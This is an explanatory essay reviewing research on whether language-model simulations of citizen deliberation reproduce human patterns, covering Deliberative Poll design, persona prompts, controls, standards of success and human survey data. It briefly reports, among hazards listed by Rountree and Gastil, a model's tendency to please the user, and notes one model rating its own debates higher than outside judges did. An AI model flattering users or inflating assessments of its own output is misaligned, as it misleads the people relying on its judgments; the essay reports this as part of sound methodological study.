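# Can language model simulations of deliberating groups reproduce the known patterns of human deliberation?

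## How a group deliberation is held and how it is simulated

Deliberation is discussion in which a group examines a problem carefully, listens respectfully to different points of view and works towards a reasoned judgment. Over the past thirty years, organizers in many countries have brought ordinary citizens together to deliberate on policy questions. Some researchers now simulate such discussions with a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT). They give the model descriptions of several people, have it write what each person says in turn, and record how the opinions it attributes to them change.

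*The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (Rountree and Gastil, 2026) describes the minipublic as the gold standard among human deliberative events. A minipublic is a randomly selected group of citizens who resemble the wider public and who get the time, information and guidance to think an issue through. Citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries and Deliberative Polls are all minipublics. An assembly normally ends in recommendations, while a Deliberative Poll ends in a survey that repeats the questions of an earlier one. The two surveys provide a numerical record of how opinion moved, which a simulation can try to match.

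### The stages of a Deliberative Poll

The political scientist James Fishkin originated the Deliberative Poll in 1988. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* reports that more than 150 have since been held in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. The format responds to what social scientists call rational ignorance. One citizen's opinion has so little effect on policy that studying the issue is hardly worth the effort, so a conventional poll collects impressions of headlines.

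Organizers first survey a random, representative sample of the population. They invite members of that sample to a weekend event and send them briefing materials with the arguments for and against each proposal. At the event, according to a Stanford University flyer, they randomly assign participants to small groups with trained moderators. The groups discuss the proposals and draft questions for competing experts and politicians to answer in plenary sessions. Participants then answer the original survey again. Fishkin and Luskin, describing a European poll, also list a questionnaire on arrival, which lets analysts separate the effect of reading at home from the effect of the weekend.

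Each question yields two percentages, one from before the deliberation and one from after. In Poznań, Poland, where participants discussed a football stadium in November 2009, the share who wanted a private operator to run it commercially rose from 28 to 48 percent. Careful organizers also survey a control group that does not deliberate, because opinions can change for other reasons. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll with 202 participants from across the United States, 52 from Colorado, and control groups. America in One Room, a 2019 gathering of over 500 American voters that Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) analyzed, also had a control group.

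The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab interprets the changes in opinion during a Deliberative Poll as the conclusions the public would reach if people had the chance to become more informed and engaged. The poll therefore uses a sample to estimate what the public would conclude in a situation that never occurs. A simulated poll adds a second estimate, of what the sample would have concluded.

### Language models, personas and agents

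A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by making that prediction over and over. A setting called temperature controls how random its choices are. At zero, the model always picks the most likely continuation, and at one, it draws at random according to the predicted probabilities. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Too Open for Opinion?* that even a multiple-choice answer often begins as free text, which researchers then match to one of the options.

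A persona is the description of a person that the model is told to speak for. It may be a single line with age, sex and party, or a page of biography. An agent is one instance of the model that speaks and answers surveys as one persona. In the debates in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024), each turn starts with a prompt that contains the agent's background story, the topic and the conversation so far, and the model generates the next reply. Nothing else carries over between turns. Usually a single model generates the replies for every agent, so the participants in a simulated group differ only in the text that researchers give the model.

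### One simulated discussion, step by step

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) publish their prompts in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, so it is easy to follow their design through a single run. One of their policy questions is whether South Korea should tackle environmental problems mainly through stronger penalties and law enforcement or put voluntary efforts by citizens and firms first.

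The researchers start with 640 personas from a published, census-based collection, with equal numbers for each combination of sex, age group, education and region. Each prompt tells the model that it is a South Korean citizen, then gives the persona's profile and a short life story. The researchers ask each agent privately which of two positions it is closer to, with no neutral option. They randomize the order of the positions across personas so that a habit of picking the first option does not distort the totals. They then use the answers to form a group of six agents, three on each side.

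To start the discussion, the program gives the first speaker a prompt containing its persona, the issue, the two positions, a note that no one has spoken yet and an instruction to reply in two to four sentences. The program adds the reply to a shared transcript, and each following speaker's prompt includes the replies so far, until all six have spoken. After three rounds in random speaking order, the transcript has eighteen turns.

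Each agent answers the survey again after every round, so it answers four times in all. In these later surveys, the prompt includes the transcript so far and repeats the question in the same words. The program never copies the answers into the transcript, so no speaker's prompt contains a survey answer, whether the speaker's own or another agent's. Taubenfeld and colleagues had kept the survey separate from the debate in the same way. *SAUCE* (2024), which documents the software they ran, explains that survey questions left in the history could influence the debate and the later ratings.

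This run includes the first survey, small group and last survey of a Deliberative Poll, but not the briefing, moderator or experts. In a second study, Jang and colleagues follow the real event more closely. They build agents from the survey records of respondents to a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors, and they add short summaries of both sides' arguments before the discussion. They still describe their discussion stage as thinner than the real three-day session.

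### What the designer has to decide

Other teams simulate deliberation quite differently. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026), groups of five agents talk for two rounds about topics from real citizens' assemblies. Wali and Tayyab (2026) leave conversation out of their main test in *Before You Poll with LLMs*. They survey the agents before and after giving them the balanced briefing, then compare the shift in the agents' answers with the human shift.

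| Simulation | Source of the personas | Agents in a group | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Life stories that a language model wrote to order, half Republican and half Democrat | 2 or 3 | Varied |
| Jang and colleagues | Census-based profiles; in the second study, records of real respondents | 6 | 3 |
| Flechtner | None in the main study; in a pilot, value profiles from clusters of citizens' survey answers | 5 | 2 |
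| Wali and Tayyab | 13 attributes of each real participant, such as party, income and housing | None in the main test | None |

The source of the personas probably matters mainly because it determines what a simulation can be checked against. Researchers can compare the answers of an agent built from a real participant's record with that person's own, but an invented partisan has no real counterpart. Researchers also have to decide how much opinion to write into a persona. Taubenfeld and colleagues had the model give each partisan a stance on the topics under debate, while Flechtner described what each persona considers important but left out its policy preferences, so that the agent would have to work those out.

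Researchers must also decide whether to remind an agent of its first answer. Wali and Tayyab do not, because the human participants also filled in the second survey without seeing their first one. But a person who said in August that immigration should fall will generally remember holding that view in September, whereas an agent has no access to its earlier answer unless the prompt includes it. However, a reminder such as "you support this side" can look like an instruction to keep supporting it. Jang and colleagues therefore run the discussion three ways: with no reminder, with a one-line reminder in the first round, and with an opening turn in which the agent argues for its side.

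Designers also decide what form the answers take. Most researchers use fixed options, which are easy to count and to compare with a human survey. Ma and colleagues reviewed 53 studies from an earlier catalog of language model simulations and found that only 11 included any free text. They argue for more free text because fixed options hide the reasoning behind an answer and any view the researcher did not anticipate.

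### Why people want simulated deliberation

The obvious reasons to simulate a deliberation are cost and speed. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) note in *HABERMOLT* that citizens' assemblies are expensive, slow to convene and open to only a small part of the population. Wali and Tayyab imagine a government agency that wants to know how voters would receive a new tax. Instead of paying for citizen panels, the agency has a model play 10,000 personas, shows them balanced arguments and measures how their opinions shift.

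An organizer could also simulate a deliberation before the real event to see which arguments come up and where disagreement is likely to persist. *Simulating Open Democracy*, a project on the program of an April 2026 conference, uses language models as citizens to test how different institutional rules affect consensus.

The most ambitious use is value elicitation, which means finding out what people value, or would value after reflection, to guide a decision or an AI system. One example is alignment researcher Jan Leike's proposal for a simulated deliberative democracy. When a simulated rehearsal goes wrong, the organizer loses some preparation time, and the real event then corrects the error. Value elicitation may have no real event afterwards, in which case an error in the simulation directly affects the decision.

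Simulation is easily confused with two other uses of AI in deliberation. Low and colleagues distinguish the three by the role of the human. An AI mediator drafts statements or summaries for people who are deliberating. An AI delegate speaks for one user, who can inspect and correct what it said. In a simulation, no human takes part, and the people whom the personas resemble cannot object to what the personas say.

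### Rountree and Gastil's proposal

In the *Journal of Deliberative Democracy*, John Rountree and John Gastil argue that scholars and practitioners should use simulations to support human deliberation, but that a model should never settle policy. They say that fully replacing human deliberation would be an "anti-democratic shortcut", a phrase they take from the philosopher Cristina Lafont, because decision makers would defer blindly to a program's output.

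Unlike the agent loop above, their method produces everything in a single ChatGPT conversation. The user asks for ten personas, asks which perspectives are missing, and has the model rewrite the ten to include them. The model divides the personas into two groups, the user provides background information, and the model writes each group's discussion as a script. The groups first list the values at stake. The personas are then reshuffled, and each new group proposes ten policy options. After a second reshuffle, the groups discuss the pros, cons and trade-offs of every option. Finally, the model is told to rank the options for each persona in a way that is consistent with that persona's values. The personas are not surveyed before the discussion, so this procedure alone cannot show whether any of them changed their opinion.

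Rountree and Gastil describe two uses in detail. The first is training facilitators. A trainee watches a simulated discussion, interrupts it, sees how the personas respond, and can then replay the same group with a different approach. The second is consulting the public in an emergency. They imagine a New Zealand health official who learns of a new virus and has 72 hours to gather public input. The official generates a simulated deliberation in minutes, edits a five-page summary, and sends it to affected communities so that they have something concrete to respond to. Rountree and Gastil also briefly suggest that simulations could make experiments on deliberation affordable. A randomized trial needs many events when the whole event is the unit of analysis, and few researchers can pay for them.

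These uses need very different amounts of realism. A trainee can learn from personas that are merely plausible. The health official needs the simulation to raise the concerns that real communities have, though those communities still get to reply. An experiment on meeting design is useful only if simulated groups react to the design as human groups would. The article is also less consistent about replacement than its main thesis suggests. At one point it proposes that local governments short of money could use simulations instead of advisory minipublics, which would leave the simulation as the only deliberation.

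The two authors list several hazards: training data that favors dominant viewpoints, invented facts, a tendency to please the user, and leaks of personal information, which they consider especially hard to manage. They also concede that simulation gives citizens none of the knowledge or political confidence that people can gain by taking part. They say explicitly that it is an open question whether simulated groups behave like human ones. Their ethical argument assumes that high-quality simulations are possible, and they recommend comparing opinion shifts in simulated groups with those in human experiments.

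Simulations can be compared with four patterns from research on human groups. The first is opinion change among samples of citizens in Deliberative Polls, where the Stanford lab reports statistically significant changes in every poll so far. The second is group polarization, in which people who already lean the same way discuss an issue and their average opinion tends to move further in that direction. The third is that disagreement often lasts. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that between 24 and 57 percent of the human groups it examines reached full consensus on a logic puzzle, depending on the scoring rule. The fourth is that successful deliberation tends to increase meta-consensus, a shared understanding of which considerations matter and how they bear on the options, whether or not the participants agree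 on the answer.

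## What counts as reproducing a human pattern

A simulated Deliberative Poll can end with the right percentage and still get almost everything else about the human event wrong. Six properties can match or fail to match:

1. the starting opinions, before anyone has spoken
2. the direction of change, up or down
3. the size of the change
4. the spread of opinion, both among the individuals in a group and from one group to the next
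5. the dependence on conditions, such as who is in the group or how it reaches decisions
6. the cause of the change, which in a deliberation should at least partly be what other people said

Starting-opinion match covers the opinions before discussion, and opinion-change match covers direction and size.

An invented example shows how these can differ. Two groups of four people rate a carbon tax from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly for). In group A, a farmer explains how the tax refund would work, and most members become more favorable to the tax. Nobody in group B mentions the refund, and its members' ratings move further apart. Researchers then simulate both groups with agents that start from the same ratings. As checks, they find other people with those starting ratings who read the briefing but never meet, and they also run the agents as sealed monologues, in which each agent sees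 only its own earlier turns.

| | Ratings before | Ratings after | Average after | Average after, without hearing others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, group A | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5, 7, 8, 8 | 7 | 5 |
| People, group B | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 7, 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Agents, group A | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Agents, group B | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 |

The people and the agents both go from an average of 5 to an average of 6, so the simulation passes on starting opinions, direction and size. It fails on spread, because all eight agents end with the same rating, while the people end slightly further apart than they began (their standard deviation rises from 2.2 to 2.6) and the human groups end two points apart. It also fails on cause, because the agents reach 6 even without hearing from anyone else. The simulation gives the right answer to an official who only needs the average rating,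 but the wrong answer to one who wants to know whether discussion would settle the issue or whether the refund argument is worth making. The example does not test dependence on conditions, since both groups start with the same mix of opinions.

### How the levels come apart in practice

Starting opinions are the easiest level to check because an ordinary survey is enough. But matching them is only weak evidence that a simulation gets opinion change right. An agent that answers ten points too high both before and after deliberation still shows the right change, while an agent whose first answer is accurate can then shift in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount.

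Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether models that give realistic answers also estimate treatment effects accurately. They used three small commercial models to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. In predicting participants' answers, the models' errors were only 1.07 times as large as those of two standard regression models, but in estimating the effects of the messages, they were 2.1 times as large. Across countries, the two kinds of error were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.10). Choosing the prompt that produced the most realistic answers made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. These results may not carry over to group discussions with current models, because the participants read the messages alone and the models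 tested are old.

Wali and Tayyab sort the result on each question by direction and size into one of four categories: match, overshoot (the right direction but too far), reversal (the wrong direction) and rigidity (almost no change). They recommend using a small human sample to scale down an overshoot, but not using a model at all if it shows reversal on questions about people's own or opposing political groups.

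A simulation cannot reproduce the size of a human effect if its baseline is too close to the maximum. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, simulated an experiment in which an AI facilitator helped groups of five people bring up 2.9 more facts, out of a possible 30. Without a facilitator, their simulated groups with Claude Sonnet 5.5 already brought up 27.24 facts on average, so a facilitator could have added at most 2.76, less than the human effect.

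Averages can hide how behavior depends on conditions. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a human experiment by Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker in which the effect of a group's gender mix on participation depended on the voting rule. A simulation could get average participation right without reproducing that dependence. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the average effects in a large set of survey experiments, but only weakly with how those effects differed by gender or ethnicity.

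A simulation can also reproduce how a change in belief varies between people but get the average change wrong. In another test, Shao and colleagues used a message about how many Americans want to fight global warming. People who had underestimated that number the most revised their beliefs the most, and the simulation reproduced this relationship quite closely (a slope of -0.162, against -0.182 in people). But the average change in belief in the simulation was only about a fifth of the average in people.

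Cause is probably the hardest level to establish. Six agents may end up on the same side because they persuaded one another, or because each separately drifted towards the model's default stance, its position when it has no persona. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, found a clear case of a misleading total. In a simulated game where cooperation was supposed to spread from player to player, some of the rules they gave the agents changed contributions in the first period, before any agent had seen what its partners did.

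### What each control rules out

The simplest control is to repeat the survey without any discussion. In tests by Jang and colleagues, repeating the question changed between 5 and 30 percent of answers, depending on the model, and that amount of change is noise. The control is especially important when researchers choose agents by their first answer. If nine in ten agents favor a policy and a balanced group needs three opponents, some of those opponents may have opposed it only by chance and will tend to switch to support when asked again. Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that they lack this control.

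Repeating the survey leaves out the writing that agents do in a discussion. The sealed monologue includes it. Each agent takes all its turns and answers all the surveys, but its transcript contains only its own words. If the group's average answers end up the same as in the live discussion, the change did not depend on reading the other agents' messages. Jang and colleagues found that this was largely the case. Equal averages can still hide some influence, because the messages might move one agent towards a policy and another away from it. So they also ran the monologues twice and checked, for each group, whether a live debate differed from a monologue by more than the two monologue runs differed from each other.

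The monologue is harder to interpret when a question has a correct answer, because agents that each solve a puzzle alone will agree without having heard one another. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* includes a version of this control and notes that such agreement may simply reflect skill at the task.

Another control tests whether any long text placed before a question changes the answer, whatever the text is about. Wali and Tayyab replaced the policy briefing with Wikipedia articles on topics such as pasta, gardening and chess, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The answers still shifted, so researchers cannot attribute all of the shift after a real briefing to its arguments.

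Models may also reproduce the published result of a famous deliberation from their training data. All six models that Jang and colleagues tested could state what the South Korean panel on the two nuclear reactors had recommended. The researchers therefore gave the plant a fictional name, removed the date and disguised the nearby towns. If agreement with the real outcome falls after such a change, memorization probably produced some of the original agreement. The disguise was incomplete, because the summaries still mentioned the Fukushima accident and the plant's real costs.

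Researchers can rule out the possibility that a model memorized the answers by making their predictions before the human answers exist. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, did this for 22 new questions in a survey of Baltimore and its surrounding county. They registered the simulated answers in July 2026, before the survey went out. Teams that simulate deliberation could do the same in the weeks before a real event.

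Researchers also have to score people and agents in the same way, and even the same code can score them differently if their final answers were collected differently. In the human data used in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, about a fifth of the participants never posted a message, and the default scoring treated their last recorded choice as their final answer. The simulation instead prompted every agent for a final answer. One silent person with an outdated choice could therefore break a human group's consensus, which could not happen in a simulated group.

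Scoring errors that are small on average can still distort a comparison if they differ between conditions. In the facilitator experiment, Shao and colleagues had a person recount the facts that an AI labeler had counted in 15 simulated groups. The two counts differed by an average of 0.07 facts per group. But in the five groups that used the model Mistral, the labeler overcounted in one condition and undercounted in the other, which changed the difference between having a facilitator and not having one by 1.17 facts.

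Finally, researchers need to try several models and prompt wordings. Running one prompt a thousand times gives a precise result for that prompt only. In a simulated public-goods game, Liu and colleagues found that different wordings of a rule about disliking inequality could move the outcome in opposite directions. Moving the same sentence to another place in an agent's profile could also change its effect.

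These controls don't help if the people and the agents went through different events. Wali and Tayyab's main test left out the discussion, and they acknowledge that a mismatch could come from this omission as well as from the model.

### Three standards of success

Researchers also need to decide how close a simulation must come to the human result. They can count a pattern as reproduced if the human value lies inside the simulation's 95 percent interval, roughly the range of results the simulation would give with other samples of groups. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* uses this rule, which was planned before the main runs. Average accuracy on the puzzle rose in 41 percent of the human groups, compared with 61 and 85 percent of the simulated groups in the model's two modes. Neither interval included 41 percent, so the simulation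 did not reproduce the human pattern under this rule.

This rule favors small simulations. Twenty simulated groups produce a wide interval that easily includes the human value, while ten thousand produce a very narrow one that can exclude it even when the difference is trivial. The rule also treats the human value as exact, although it too comes from a limited sample.

Researchers can avoid both problems by deciding in advance how large an error they would tolerate. They then test whether the error stays within that margin once they allow for the uncertainty in both samples. But Shao and colleagues show that many human effects are so small that a program which always predicts no change would pass. This happens whenever

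|b| + 1.645 × SE < δ

where b is the human effect, SE is its standard error (how much the estimate typically varies from sample to sample) and δ is the margin. In one of the experiments they reconstructed, the effect was 0.031 standard deviations and its standard error 0.030. The left side is then 0.080, which is below their margin of 0.10. In a separate set of 70 survey experiments, GPT-4 passed a test of this type on 58 effects, and a constant prediction of zero would have passed on 42 of those.

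Deliberative Polls can have the same problem. During the three-day session of the South Korean reactor poll, support for finishing the reactors went from 59.3 to 59.2 percent of those who chose a side. Agents that started at the right level and ignored the discussion would have matched that result.

The human data also limit how strict the test can be. No independent simulation can pass with a margin below 1.645 times the human standard error, however many groups are simulated. In the facilitator experiment, which had 70 human groups in each condition, that minimum is 1.33 facts, almost half of the effect.

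Another standard is that simulated and human changes should correlate across questions. A correlation of 1 means that the simulated changes rise in a straight line with the human ones, but the errors can still be large. Suppose people change by -2, 0 and +2 points on three questions and agents change by +3, +5 and +7. The correlation is 1, although the agents moved the wrong way on the first question and 5 points too far on the other two.

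Predictions that correlate highly with human results are still useful for identifying which effects are larger. Across the 156 effects in the 70 survey experiments, GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.81 with the human results. Some human data helped correct the predicted sizes. When Shao and colleagues rescaled the predictions for each experiment by a factor estimated from the others, the number of passes rose from 58 to 76.

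Under the remaining standard, a simulation should predict a human sample about as well as a second human sample would. Bafna and colleagues estimated how well one human sample predicts another by splitting their 1,161 respondents into random halves a thousand times. For each split, they measured how closely the two halves agreed in their rankings of the 22 questions. They then compared the simulation's ranking with the half-samples' rankings in the same way.

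| Questions ranked by | One human half against the other | Simulation against one human half |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Variance of answers | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Difference between full-time employed and unemployed | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.35 | 0.03 |

Compared with how well a second sample of people did, the correlation of 0.51 is a better result than the 0.71. The second sample did hardly better than 0.51, whereas 0.71 is far below what people achieved. The result for variance was poor, and the simulated respondents also agreed with one another more than the real ones did.

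*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes a related measure, the equivalent sample size. This is the amount of human data an ordinary prediction algorithm would need in order to predict as well as the language model.

A second human sample seems the fairest of the three standards, because it allows for the noise in human results without anyone having to guess its size. In deliberation, members of a group influence one another, so researchers would have to keep each group whole when splitting an event into two samples. Because all the groups in one event share a briefing and experts, the two halves will probably agree more than two separate events would. A full test would therefore need a repeat of the event, which is expensive.

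### Is an exact match too strict?

One objection is that human groups differ, so it is unreasonable to expect a simulation to match any of them exactly. This is clearly right for a single group. In the carbon tax example, one human group ended at 7 and the other at 5, so ending at 6 would not count against a simulated group.

However, the objection applies only to random variation. If simulated groups err in the same direction every time, for example by agreeing too much, running more of them does not remove the error. A simulation should also reproduce the variation between human groups, so one in which every group ends at 6 is wrong.

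A better argument for leniency is that some uses don't need as close a match to human groups. Zhu and colleagues want to know which treatments are worth testing on real groups, such as describing a choice in terms of losses to see whether groups accept more risk. The direction of the effect is often enough for that, and their simulated groups got it right in five of six comparisons. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because random guessing would do at least as well about one time in nine, and the six comparisons come from only three tasks. Zhu and colleagues also measure how much members still disagree after discussion, so they can tell when a simulation gets the direction right but the spread of opinions wrong.

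In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish exploratory from confirmatory research. Adjusting prompts or models until the agents seem interchangeable with people can be good enough for exploring ideas. To confirm a claim about people, they recommend also collecting some human data and using it to correct the simulated results statistically.

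### Why a good transcript is weak evidence

Simulated discussions can read very well, with agents who give reasons, answer one another and stay polite. Researchers can measure these qualities with the Discourse Quality Index, a coding scheme for political debate that Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003. In the version that Jang and colleagues use, a coder scores each contribution on justification (0 to 3), appeal to the common good (0 to 2) and respect (0 to 2). They add a score for reciprocity, which is 1 if the contribution responds to a specific earlier point and 0 otherwise.

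*Towards Deliberating Agents*, a 2024 workshop paper by Karanam, Jahanbakhsh and Koyejo, adapted the index for language models and combined it with measures of how believable the agents were. Models such as GPT-4o scored 9.41 out of 10 for justified reasoning, but only 2.43 for storytelling and 3.41 for asking questions. According to the paper, people typically show the reverse profile, telling stories well but struggling to justify their positions. The agents' excellent reasoning was therefore also a difference from people.

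Jang and colleagues tested more recent models and found a more basic problem, which is that agents scored slightly higher in monologues than in debates. Models from two other companies judged 35 debates between GPT-6-sol agents, along with monologues that the same agents produced without hearing each other. The monologues scored 2.15 for justification, 1.43 for the common good and 1.28 for respect, compared with 1.95, 1.34 and 1.25 for the debates. The respect scale also counts respect for counterarguments, so an agent can score well on it without having heard anyone.

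They also compared debates in which 47 percent of the agents changed sides with debates in which a stated starting position had kept every agent from changing. The debates without any change scored higher on respect (1.95 against 1.25) and reciprocity (0.96 against 0.85). Karanam and colleagues, by contrast, had reported a strong positive correlation between how respectful agents were and how much they changed their opinions, so respect does not seem to be a reliable sign of persuasion. People can listen carefully and reply courteously without changing their view, so the scores may describe the quality of a conversation fairly well without showing whether it changed anyone's opinion.

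The scores are unreliable even as a measure of quality. When two of the researchers independently scored a sample of the same contributions, their agreement on justification was only 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-6-sol gave its own debates 2.75 out of 3 for justification, while the two outside models gave them 1.95.

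## How people's opinions change in Deliberative Polls

Opinions changed in different ways in two Deliberative Polls. In America in One Room, people who already had strong views moved a long way along a scale, while in a 2017 poll on two South Korean nuclear reactors, much of the movement came from people who had been undecided.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, organizers brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend, and all but three stayed to the end. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor) before the event and again just before leaving. Each stayed in the same group of about 13 people throughout, and the groups alternated between their own discussions and question sessions with experts. A control group of 844 people answered both surveys but received no briefing and did not take part in any discussions.

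Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, focus on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. On each, at least 15 percent of Democrats started at one end of the scale and at least 15 percent of Republicans at the other, and most of the others who took a side leaned toward their party's end. After the weekend, the parties' averages were closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. The change was statistically significant against the control group on 20, including one proposal that both parties ended up supporting.

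| Proposal | Republicans' average | Democrats' average |
|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally | 7.9 → 5.3 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.2 → 6.2 | 7.2 → 8.6 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 2.7 → 1.4 | 6.8 → 3.5 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 3.3 → 2.6 | 8.3 → 6.3 |
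| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 3.0 | 8.1 → 7.9 |

Some of these changes are very large for one weekend. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to leave before applying fell from 79 to 40 percent, and Democratic support for the newborn bond fell from 62 to 21 percent. But the two parties rarely both moved towards the middle. On refugees, Republicans moved towards the Democrats while Democrats moved further away. On the minimum wage, both parties became less favorable, and the gap narrowed because Democrats moved more. On the Green New Deal, the gap widened slightly. A simulation in which both sides drift towards 5 would therefore reproduce the narrower gap on most proposals but get many of the movements wrong.

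Participants also rated both parties on a feeling thermometer, where a higher number means warmer feelings. Democrats' rating of the Republican Party rose from 19.5 to 32.6, and Republicans' rating of the Democratic Party rose from 20.2 to 34.6. In the control group, both ratings fell by less than one point. Some hostility remained, as Democrats still rated their own party much higher, at 73.9. People with more extreme policy views generally warmed more toward the other party. Republicans who had given extreme answers on at least 16 of the 26 proposals warmed by 24 points, but there were only ten of them.

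### The Shin-Kori reactors, survey by survey

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after promising to move the country away from nuclear power. Two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, were then almost 30 percent complete. The government stopped construction and let a public deliberation decide whether to resume it. Kim, Lee and Lim (2018) report in *A Study on the deliberative poll in decision making process* that officials designed the process without consulting Fishkin, but that it had the main stages of a Deliberative Poll.

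The organizing committee began by surveying about 20,000 people. It then invited 500 people, of whom 478 attended an orientation in September and 471 voted at the end, according to Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation. In the month or so between the orientation and a three-day session in October, participants could study online lectures and, for roughly the last two weeks, a 70-page sourcebook. Their average score on a knowledge test rose from 2.8 to 4.8 and then to 6.0.

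The committee ran four surveys in total, with the third and fourth on either side of the three-day session. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, count about 130 undecided participants in the third survey and about 13 in the fourth. Among those who had chosen a side, the share in favor of finishing the reactors stayed at 59 percent. Together, these numbers imply roughly the following:

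| | Finish the reactors | Abandon them | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third survey, before the session | 200 | 140 | 130 |
| Fourth survey, after the session | 270 | 190 | 13 |
| Final count, with everyone choosing | 275 | 196 | none |

The last row is exact and comes from Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*. This head count gives a split of 58.4 to 41.6 percent, slightly closer than the official 59.5 to 40.5 percent. During the three days, support for finishing the reactors grew by about 70 people and support for abandoning them by about 50. If nobody switched sides, the undecided split roughly six to four, like those who had already decided, so more than a hundred people could form an opinion without changing the percentage among the decided.

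Some people probably did switch. *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project* (Jung, 2017) quotes the committee's chair as saying that many participants in their twenties and thirties had changed their views. Opinions also began to shift before October. *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea* (Isozaki, 2018) describes support for finishing the reactors as growing gradually over the surveys while people who had been unsure formed opinions.

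The vote was not an endorsement of nuclear power in general. Power Magazine reports that in the fourth survey, 53.2 percent of participants wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, 35.5 percent wanted no change and 9.7 percent wanted more. According to Isozaki, participants wanted to reduce nuclear power but did not think renewable energy could replace it immediately. A simulation that matched the vote could still misrepresent what participants wanted from energy policy.

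### Net and gross change

Net change is the difference between a group's average opinion before and after deliberation. Gross change is how much individual members' opinions changed, regardless of direction. One way to measure it is to average the sizes of these changes.

Suppose six people rate a policy from 0 to 10, with 5 as the midpoint:

| | Ana | Ben | Cho | Dev | Eli | Fay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
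| Before | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| After, if some trade places | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| After, if everyone moves up by one | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 |

When some people trade places, four of the six switch sides and the six move an average of 3 points each, but the net change is zero. The spread also stays the same, because the six ratings are the same numbers in a different order. Agents that never changed their answers would therefore match this group's average and spread exactly. When everyone moves up by one point, net and gross change are both 1 and nobody switches sides.

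*The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (Westwood, 2015) analyzes an online Deliberative Poll on the 2004 US primaries. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the government should reduce subsidies that protect American farms and industries. The average moved only from 3.04 to 2.99, but 26 percent of participants moved to a more extreme position and 22 percent to a less extreme one.

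A control group shows how much of the gross change comes from asking people the same questions twice. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) compares participants with controls in two online Deliberative Polls that Stanford ran with Meta. The 2022 poll, on bullying and safety in virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries and 6,101 controls. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants and 1,094 controls.

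They measured what they call opinion mixing, the extent to which people change places relative to one another. Take every possible pair of participants and check whether the one who gave the higher rating before deliberation still does so afterwards. If C pairs keep their order and D pairs reverse it, Kendall's rank correlation is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A value of 1 means every pair kept its order, and lower values mean more mixing. In the example, τ is 1 when everyone moves up by one. When some people trade places, 8 of the 15 pairs keep their order and 7 reverse it, so τ is 1/15, or about 0.07.

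| Median across questions | 2022, deliberators | 2022, controls | 2023, deliberators | 2023, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Change in variance | -4.0% | -6.8% | -9.3% | -5.8% |

Deliberators mixed more than controls on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023, so the effect is very consistent, but it is small. In 2022, about 65 of every 100 pairs of controls kept their order (τ = 0.296), compared with about 62 of every 100 pairs of deliberators. Most of the mixing therefore happened without any deliberation. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra mixing reflects genuine reconsideration, which is plausible, but less stable answers would produce the same result.

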